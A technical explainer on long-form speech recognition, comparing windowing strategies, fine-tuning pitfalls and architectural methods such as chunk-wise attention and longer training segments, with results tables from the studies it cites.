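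A detector can also cut in unhelpful places. Xie, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following*, built a speech LLM for a research competition and tried three ways of dividing recordings. One made a cut every 30 seconds, one used a voice activity detector, and a hybrid also split any long stretch at its longest pause. On 21 scientific talks, these were the results:

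| Method | Talks with runaway output | WER, all talks | WER without those talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds | 0 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Voice activity detector | 2 | 101.6% | 15.8% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 43.4% | 15.7% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that fixed 30-second cuts are the most robust choice. Nearly all of the advantage of these cuts comes from three talks in which the other methods led to long repetitions. With the detector, the number of inserted words rose from 271 to 13,969 because of two talks. The fixed cuts had no failures in 21 talks, but this may be luck, since the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13%.

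The competition's official test supports that suspicion, because it reversed the order. WER was 19.6% with fixed cuts, 17.5% with the detector and 12.6% with the hybrid. The researchers had also completed only one of two planned rounds of training. Their study is good evidence that the cutting method can greatly change the result, but not that fixed cuts are generally best.

### How long the windows should be

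For models trained on short segments, the training length is a sensible upper limit on the length of each piece, as the Google results show. Below that limit, the best length is less clear. WhisperX had almost the same WER with 15-second windows as with 30-second ones, and the main benefit of longer windows was speed.

The right length has to be found by testing the model itself, because a smaller version of a model can need different settings from the original even if its input limit is the same. To make Distil-Whisper, Gandhi and colleagues copied Whisper's encoder unchanged, kept only two layers of the decoder, and trained the smaller model on transcripts generated by Whisper. Distil-Whisper is 5.8 times as fast as Whisper, and its WER on long recordings was 0.1 points lower, which the researchers attribute to less invented text. Its encoder still accepts 30 seconds of audio, but its developers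 recommended 15-second windows for the first versions.

Xie and colleagues also compared fixed windows of four lengths on the 21 talks:

| Window | Talks with runaway output | WER without those talks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 3 | 12.6% |
| 30 s | 0 | 14.2% |
| 45 s | 2 | 12.4% |
| 60 s | 2 | 13.2% |

They chose 30 seconds because it caused no runaway output, although it had the highest WER on the talks that were transcribed successfully. The numbers rise and fall without any pattern, which suggests that chance strongly affected them. An evaluator choosing between window lengths needs far more than 21 recordings and should consider the number of failures and the WER separately.

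### What gets lost between windows

Words near the cuts are lost most often. To find out how many are affected, an operator can transcribe the same recordings twice, moving every cut by half a window the second time. Differences between the transcripts that cluster around the cuts, rather than spreading evenly through the recording, are errors from the joins.

The model also loses distant context. A speaker may introduce a colleague as "Ms Siobhan Keane" in the second minute and mention "Keane" again in the fortieth. With short windows, the model transcribes each mention without the other, and may spell the name "Keen" or "Kean". Flynn and Ragni's experiments with CTC models suggest that up to about 22 minutes of context is useful.

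Passing on the previous text is a partial substitute, but it reaches back only a short way and can spread errors, since a loop written in one window becomes context for the next. Bain and colleagues found that leaving the earlier text out was better, as including it led to more invented text and repetition. Radford and colleagues' results slightly favour including it, which lowered average WER by 0.2 points. For a system that runs without supervision, leaving it out is the safer default, because keeping each failure inside its own window matters more than that gain.

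Splitting a recording into windows harms speaker labels most. Some models write who is speaking as well as the words, but they restart the speaker numbering in each window, so "speaker 1" in one may be "speaker 3" in the next. *Murmur* measures the effect in meetings with an error rate that counts a word as correct only if it is assigned to the right speaker and falls within five seconds of the right time. On English meetings recorded with headsets, VibeVoice-ASR had an error rate of 97.9% when the researchers kept each window's original speaker numbers. Matching the speakers across windows, without changing any words, reduced the rate to 28.8%.

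To match speakers across windows, the researchers run a separate program over the whole recording that marks who speaks when. They then assign each speaker label in a window to the speaker whose talking time overlaps with it most. This works less well when people talk over each other. On one set of Mandarin meetings, a second model, MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize, had an error rate of 17.6% when it transcribed the recordings in windows and 13.6% when it transcribed them in a single pass. With perfect speaker matching, the windowed error rate would have been 14.6%, so matching errors caused three of the four added percentage points and missing context caused about one.

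### Windows or a single pass

VibeVoice-ASR and MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize can transcribe up to an hour of audio in a single pass, so windows are optional. *Murmur* tests both models with windows of 30 to 390 seconds, cut at pauses much as in WhisperX. Thirty-second windows gave the worst results on most measures that involve speakers. For VibeVoice-ASR on the headset recordings, WER scored speaker by speaker fell from 36.4% with 30-second windows to 24.1% with 330-second windows. Accuracy levelled off at a window length between 150 and 330 seconds.

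With 330-second windows, the word errors were mostly lower than in a single pass. The Mandarin figures count characters instead of words:

| Meetings | VibeVoice-ASR, single pass | VibeVoice-ASR, 330 s | MOSS, single pass | MOSS, 330 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, headsets | 30.4% | 23.8% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| English, distant microphones | 30.0% | 29.3% | 29.2% | 25.3% |
| Mandarin, AliMeeting | 40.3% | 34.6% | 16.8% | 17.4% |
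| Mandarin, AISHELL-4 | 25.0% | 23.0% | 14.0% | 14.3% |

Most of the advantage of windows seems to come from limiting the damage of loops, so it is not good evidence that these models understand speech better with less context. VibeVoice-ASR looped on between 2% and 19% of single-pass runs, depending on the dataset, and a looping recording counts as completely wrong. In one single-pass run on the 16 headset recordings, its WER was 27.4% overall but 22.6% without the one recording that looped. The 22.6% is slightly better than the 23.8% with windows, although the windowed result includes that difficult recording.

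Loops still occur when a recording is split into windows. In one run on AliMeeting, VibeVoice-ASR looped in 13 of 177 windows, or 7%. Each loop spoiled at most five and a half minutes of a meeting instead of the whole transcript. The researchers tried to suppress loops with a penalty on repeated words, but every setting that worked reliably also harmed good transcripts.

Windows also save time, because the computer can process them in parallel. On the headset recordings, VibeVoice-ASR took an average of 109 seconds per meeting in a single pass and 42 seconds with windows, including the time to identify the speakers. *Murmur* reduces this to 38 seconds with a second, finer set of windows. A very small version of Whisper drafts a transcript of 30-second pieces, and the large model checks this draft several tokens at a time, which is faster than generating each token itself. The large model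 accepts only the tokens that it would have produced itself, so the missing context in the short pieces doesn't affect the final transcript. For the much smaller MOSS model, checking the draft took more time than it saved.

WhisperX with Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 26.3% on the headset recordings, worse than VibeVoice-ASR with long windows but better than VibeVoice-ASR in a single pass. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of window length. But it shows that a model that accepts an hour of audio isn't always the better choice for transcribing an hour-long meeting.

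The results favour windows of a few minutes when the speakers' identities matter and the model can handle windows that long. Shorter windows are enough for the words alone, because word errors level off sooner than speaker errors as windows get longer. Whisper and similar models can't take windows of a few minutes, so 30-second windows cut at pauses are a reasonable starting point for them.

Shorter windows limit how much text each failure can affect, but they also mean more windows that can fail. An hour-long recording contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing, independently of the others, 11% of such recordings will contain at least one failed window. One window holds less than 1% of the recording, so a check on the joined text could miss the failure. The checks for loops, missing words and uncovered speech therefore have to run on every window before the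 software joins the texts.

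## Training models to handle longer audio

Developers can train a model to handle longer input instead of splitting recordings into windows. Many start by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on their own recordings. A mistake in preparing those recordings can make the model's failures on long audio worse.

### Text without audio

In the forum thread *Whisper fine tuning on custom audio data*, a participant explains that Whisper's preprocessing pads or truncates training audio to 30 seconds. That step doesn't shorten the transcript. If a developer fine-tunes Whisper on the 45-second clip, the model receives audio of about 75 words but a reference transcript of all 112.

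Training raises the probability of each reference token, given the audio and the earlier tokens. The audio contains no evidence for the last 37 words, so the model can only get better at predicting them by guessing from the earlier text. Training also lowers the probability of the end token after word 75, where the transcript should stop. After training on many such pairs, a model could learn to continue with plausible sentences whenever speech fills the window.

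Moderately long pairs are the most likely to go unnoticed. Whisper's decoder has 448 positions, enough for about 138 seconds of speech at this speaker's pace and 1.3 tokens a word, so the transcript of a 45- or 90-second clip fits and causes no error. The transcript of a ten-minute recording wouldn't fit and should cause an error, unless other code shortens it.

This account of the harm is an inference, and the closest experiment tested a cruder mismatch between audio and transcript. In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) trained transformer recognisers on 360 hours of audiobooks plus recordings with entirely wrong transcripts. The additions equalled 8% or 16% of the original data, depending on the experiment.

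| Added training pairs | WER, clear speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 15.7% |
| A few recordings, each with many wrong transcripts | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| Many recordings, each with its own wrong transcript | 8.5% | 19.8% |
| Ten wrong pairs, repeated many times | 10.7% | 21.3% |
| Many recordings that share a few wrong transcripts | 16.8% | 38.7% |

The last model often output the repeated training sentences. Frieske and Shi call the other differences small and conclude that WER can't identify models prone to inventing text, but many operators would notice a rise from 15.7% to 21.3%. The models differed more clearly when Frieske and Shi added random noise to the test clips and counted how much more text each one invented.

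The first 75 words of a truncated pair are correct, so the resulting fault may be narrower. It might appear only when speech fills the whole window. If so, a test on ten-second clips would miss it.

The simplest fix is to discard every training pair whose audio exceeds 30 seconds. The program has to measure the original file, because all clips have the same length after preprocessing. Checking the word rate after preprocessing can miss these pairs, since 112 words in 30 seconds is 3.7 a second, which is fast but possible.

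Developers who need to keep the long recordings can cut the audio and text together. If the transcript is a subtitle file, another participant in the thread suggests grouping neighbouring subtitles into segments of up to 30 seconds. A third participant, who had recordings of more than 45 minutes with no timestamps, planned to split them at silences, transcribe each piece with Whisper, and look up the matching passage in the correct transcript. If Whisper skips part of a piece, the matched text may be too short. A forced aligner doesn't depend on Whisper's output, but someone still needs to check a sample of its cuts by ear.

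### Audio without text

The opposite mismatch, speech that the transcript omits, can teach a model to drop words. Arumugam, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Long-Form Speech Recognition by Jointly Modeling the Primary and Non-Primary Speakers*, found this in a Google transducer trained on voice commands, dictation and video captions. Transcripts of commands and dictation omit background speakers, while captions include everyone.

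One version of the model received a label indicating the kind of audio. The researchers ran it twice on 70 long recordings with added bursts of noise, changing only the label. They had chosen these recordings because a recogniser dropped at least 25 words in a row after the noise ended, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use.

| Model | WER | Times it dropped 25 words in a row |
|---|---|---|
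| With label, set to captions | 30.6% | 25 |
| With label, set to dictation | 68.7% | 62 |
| Without label | 39.9% | 30 |
| Without label, with speaker markers | 37.5% | 28 |

The researchers added speaker markers to address this problem. They used two other models to fill in the missing speech and mark where the main speaker and the others stop. The new model transcribes everyone, and software removes the background speakers' text when an application doesn't need it.

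Most of the reduction in dropped passages came from removing the label, since the model with neither the label nor the markers dropped only 30. But that model did worse on ordinary recordings, with a WER of 4.2% on dictation compared with 3.6% for the labelled model. Adding the markers brought the dictation WER back to 3.6%, so their main benefit is that developers can remove the label without losing accuracy.

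Arumugam and colleagues attribute the deletions to the conflicting transcription rules. The dictation data was also cleaner than the caption data and much smaller (23,000 hours compared with 600,000), so too little training on noisy audio may also have contributed. Either way, a developer who combines several datasets should check whether the transcripts in all of them include background speech.

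### What short clips can undo

Correctly matched pairs can still cause trouble if they are all short. Whisper's own method for long recordings relies on the timestamps the model writes, and fine-tuning on single sentences gives it few examples of timestamps placed across a full window. *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages for Real-World Applications* (2024) builds long training recordings from single sentences, correcting the timestamps, overlapping noise and keeping track of the speaker. The resulting model divided long recordings into segments much better than models trained on sentences, but it still did worse on audio unlike its training data.

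Short training clips may also explain why Distil-Whisper's developers recommended 15-second windows. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the model's training clips averaged 7.1 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for Whisper.

In 2022, Radford and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on high-quality transcripts would reduce Whisper's loops and unrelated text. A small dataset may not be enough to improve even ordinary accuracy. In *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), Whisper's WER was 29.7% before fine-tuning on at most ten hours per language and higher afterward, partly because a setting of 64, presumably a cap on output tokens, truncated the transcripts. With better settings, fine-tuning helped a little, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. A cap of 64 tokens would cut off the speaker in the 45-second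 example after about 20 seconds, so developers should check this setting before blaming the training.

### Training on longer segments

A model with a fixed position table needs a larger table to train on longer segments. *Mind the Gap* (Altinok, 2025) extended a medium-sized Whisper model from 30 to 40 seconds by adding 500 positions. The new entries started with random values and were trained on 100 hours of parliamentary speech, made by joining clips of 5 to 15 seconds with short silences between them.

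Altinok's training method was meant to improve the transcription of names and numbers, not to prevent failures on long audio. The model receives a 30-second stretch with five extra seconds on each side and learns to transcribe only the middle 30 seconds. If a phone number crosses the boundary between two stretches, the training transcript puts the whole number in the next stretch, whose overlapping audio contains all of it. Altinok reports better recognition and formatting of names and numbers. The 45-second clip would still be five seconds longer than the model's 40-second input.

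Flynn and Ragni went much further in their study of ten training lengths, from 10 seconds to an hour. Their main training data was 58,000 hours of podcasts. The cost of attention is the first obstacle. If T seconds of audio are divided into segments of L seconds, with r positions a second, the number of pairs is

(T / L) × (rL)² = r²TL

For the same amount of audio, the computation for attention grows in proportion to segment length. Moving from 30-second to 21.8-minute segments multiplies it by about 44, although attention is only part of the model's computation. The researchers fitted hour-long segments onto one 80 GB GPU by computing attention in blocks and using an encoder that shortens the input eightfold.

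Training also failed to converge when it began with segments longer than 20 to 30 seconds. Starting with segments of about 5 seconds and repeatedly doubling their length until they reached the target solved this problem.

Words near a cut have less context, so longer segments look better simply because they need fewer cuts. To remove this advantage, the researchers processed each test recording whole but let each position attend only to a stretch of audio as long as the model's training segments.

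Longer context reduced WER by up to 14.2% (relative) compared with the 10-second models. Gains continued up to 21.8 minutes of context, but most of the benefit came from much shorter contexts. On company earnings calls, 5.5 minutes of context reduced WER by 11.2%, almost as much as 21.8 minutes did. On every dataset, the largest single improvement came from increasing context from 10 to 20 seconds.

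Long context helps less when recordings resemble the training data. On other podcasts, context beyond 20 to 82 seconds made no meaningful difference. The benefit grew when the researchers added background music, which suggests that long context helps most with unfamiliar or difficult audio.

The rotary encodings worked best with a base frequency of 1.5 million instead of the usual 10,000. Other values up to 10 million brought no significant further improvement. A higher base slows the rotation. At 12.5 positions a second, the slowest pair of numbers turns about 300 degrees over an hour of audio with the usual base and about 2 degrees with the higher one. The slower rotation may reduce the model's preference for nearby sounds.

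The model's depth and width also mattered. On earnings calls, a very wide model with only three layers got worse when its context exceeded ten minutes, and so did a narrow model with twelve layers. Flynn and Ragni conclude that a model must be both deep and wide enough. They also found that each attention head needs vectors of at least 64 numbers. The narrow model's heads had only 32, so its width may not have been the problem. Above these minimums, a larger model was more accurate at every length but did not benefit more from long context than a smaller one. A model with 446 million parameters showed about the same relative improvement as one with 131 million.

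Training on longer segments can reduce computation. One pass through the training data with 40-second segments gave better results than three passes with 10-second segments, and a pass took about the same time at either length.

A stated training length of one hour doesn't guarantee that a model performs well on an hour of audio. Models trained on a second dataset, about a sixth the size of the first, made somewhat more errors with an hour of context than with their best length. On podcasts, WER was 28.9% at 5.5 minutes and 32.5% at an hour. This dataset had far more recordings under 10 minutes than over 20, but further training on recordings longer than an hour didn't solve the problem.

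All of these were CTC models. The study can't show whether an encoder-decoder model with the same training would still stop early or loop.

### Limiting how far the encoder can reach

Instead of training on longer audio, developers can restrict what each encoder position takes in. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Google USM*, did this for a recogniser that covers more than 100 languages. In an earlier design, each position could attend to only 128 positions on either side. But those neighbours already contain information from their own neighbours, so the reach grows with every layer. With 32 layers and positions 40 milliseconds apart, it is

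32 × 256 × 0.04 s ≈ 328 s

On long recordings, each encoder output could depend on more than five minutes of audio, but the training segments were at most 30 seconds long. Models of this kind dropped many words on long recordings. The effect depended on depth. As training continued, a 17-layer model improved steadily on long videos, while a 48-layer model with about as many parameters got worse.

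Flynn and Ragni's results fit this pattern. When they ran a six-layer model with a 20-second attention window over whole recordings, it could draw on about two minutes of context. Its WER was 26.2%, the same as when they ran it on separate, overlapping 20-second pieces. Some extra context is evidently harmless, at least in a shallow model.

Google's remedy, chunk-wise attention, divides the sequence into 8-second chunks and lets each position attend only within its own chunk. The chunk boundaries are the same in every layer, so attention never reaches further, however many layers there are. Other parts of the encoder still pass a little information across the boundaries, and the decoder receives the output for the whole recording. The researchers compared the two designs in 24-layer models on long YouTube videos:

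| Language | WER, 128 positions on each side | WER, 8-second chunks |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 14.7% |
| Korean | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Ukrainian | 15.5% | 15.3% |

This remedy helps only the encoder. Zhang and colleagues built one version with a CTC output and another with an attention decoder. The CTC version transcribed long recordings without the usual decline in accuracy, but they still had to split recordings for the attention version. On short clips, however, the attention version was more accurate, with a WER of 12.5% against 15.5% across 62 languages.

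Using eight-second chunks also loses most of the distant context that helped in the ten-length study. This tradeoff is reasonable for a model trained on segments of at most 30 seconds, because it can't learn to use ten minutes of context.

### A speech LLM that keeps short examples of each voice

*Train Short, Infer Long* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes JEDIS-LLM, a Microsoft model that was trained on clips of 15 to 20 seconds but can transcribe recordings of any length and label the speakers. Its language model processes a recording in chunks of up to 10 seconds. A stored clip of every speaker so far precedes each chunk, and the prompt includes the transcripts of those clips, so the model can give a returning speaker the same label as before.

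The software replaces a stored clip only if its text has fewer than eight words or lacks punctuation. The new clip must also be longer, and a separate voice comparison must indicate the same speaker.

On two sets of telephone calls, the system's error rates were 19.1% and 16.6%, counting words attributed to the wrong speaker as errors. The best earlier system had 20.2% and 16.9%, even though it could process each whole call before producing the labels.

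These calls had only two speakers. Each stored clip can last up to 5 seconds, so two clips and a 10-second chunk add up to at most 20 seconds, which is exactly the maximum training length. With five speakers, the total could reach 35 seconds. Shi and colleagues tested recordings with more speakers only as short clips, without stored voices, so the system's behaviour in a long meeting is unknown. In effect, the design splits audio into windows and uses stored clips to track voices across them, which doesn't make the language model itself any better at processing long input.

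### Regularisation

Before these designs, Chiu and colleagues tried in 2020 to reduce the encoder overfitting that they had found in transducers. One of their methods, SpecAugment, hides random stretches of time and bands of frequency in the training audio, so the model can't rely too heavily on any one detail. Another starts the recurrent network from random internal states, as if it were already partway through a recording. The third adds random noise to the model's weights. They added the methods one at a time and measured WER on long videos, with and without overlapping windows:

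| Training | Whole videos | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.3% | 17.0% |
| SpecAugment | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| Plus random starting states | 15.6% | 15.2% |
| Plus noise on the weights | 14.8% | 14.9% |

SpecAugment accounted for 6.4 of the 7.5 points. With all three methods, windows no longer helped, so better training could replace windows for this model.

That wasn't true of a transducer trained on audiobooks. It had a WER of 3.2% on clear audiobook speech but 99.8% on videos of 2 to 10 minutes, almost entirely because of deletions. The failure was present from early in training, and regularisation didn't fix it. Overlapping windows reduced the WER to 33.0%. Most of the remaining errors were similar-sounding words, which the researchers attribute to the limited vocabulary of audiobooks.

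### Cost, data and remaining risk

| Method | Cost | Data needed | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting fine-tuning pairs | low | transcripts with timings, or an aligner | alignment errors |
| Longer training segments | attention work grows with segment length | many long, accurately transcribed recordings | failure beyond the new length |
| Chunk-wise attention | new training, little extra computation | short segments | decoder failures, loss of distant context |
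| Stored voice clips | new training, extra audio in every chunk | conversations with speaker labels (about 10,000 hours for JEDIS-LLM) | wrong stored clips, too many speakers |
| Regularisation | new training, small code changes | existing segments | audio very different from the training data |

Correcting the pairs is worthwhile for anyone who fine-tunes a model. The other methods make sense mainly for organisations that train their own recognisers, because everyone else can get much of the benefit by using windows, which require no training. Longer segments are most justified when recordings are noisy or unlike the training data, but even then, segments of about five minutes have given better results than hour-long ones.

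Training on longer segments raises the length limit but does not remove it. A recogniser trained on hour-long segments can still receive a recording of a two-hour hearing, and its operators may be less prepared for a failure they almost never see in daily use. They still need to compare each recording's duration with the training length before transcription, and to repeat the length tests around the new limit.
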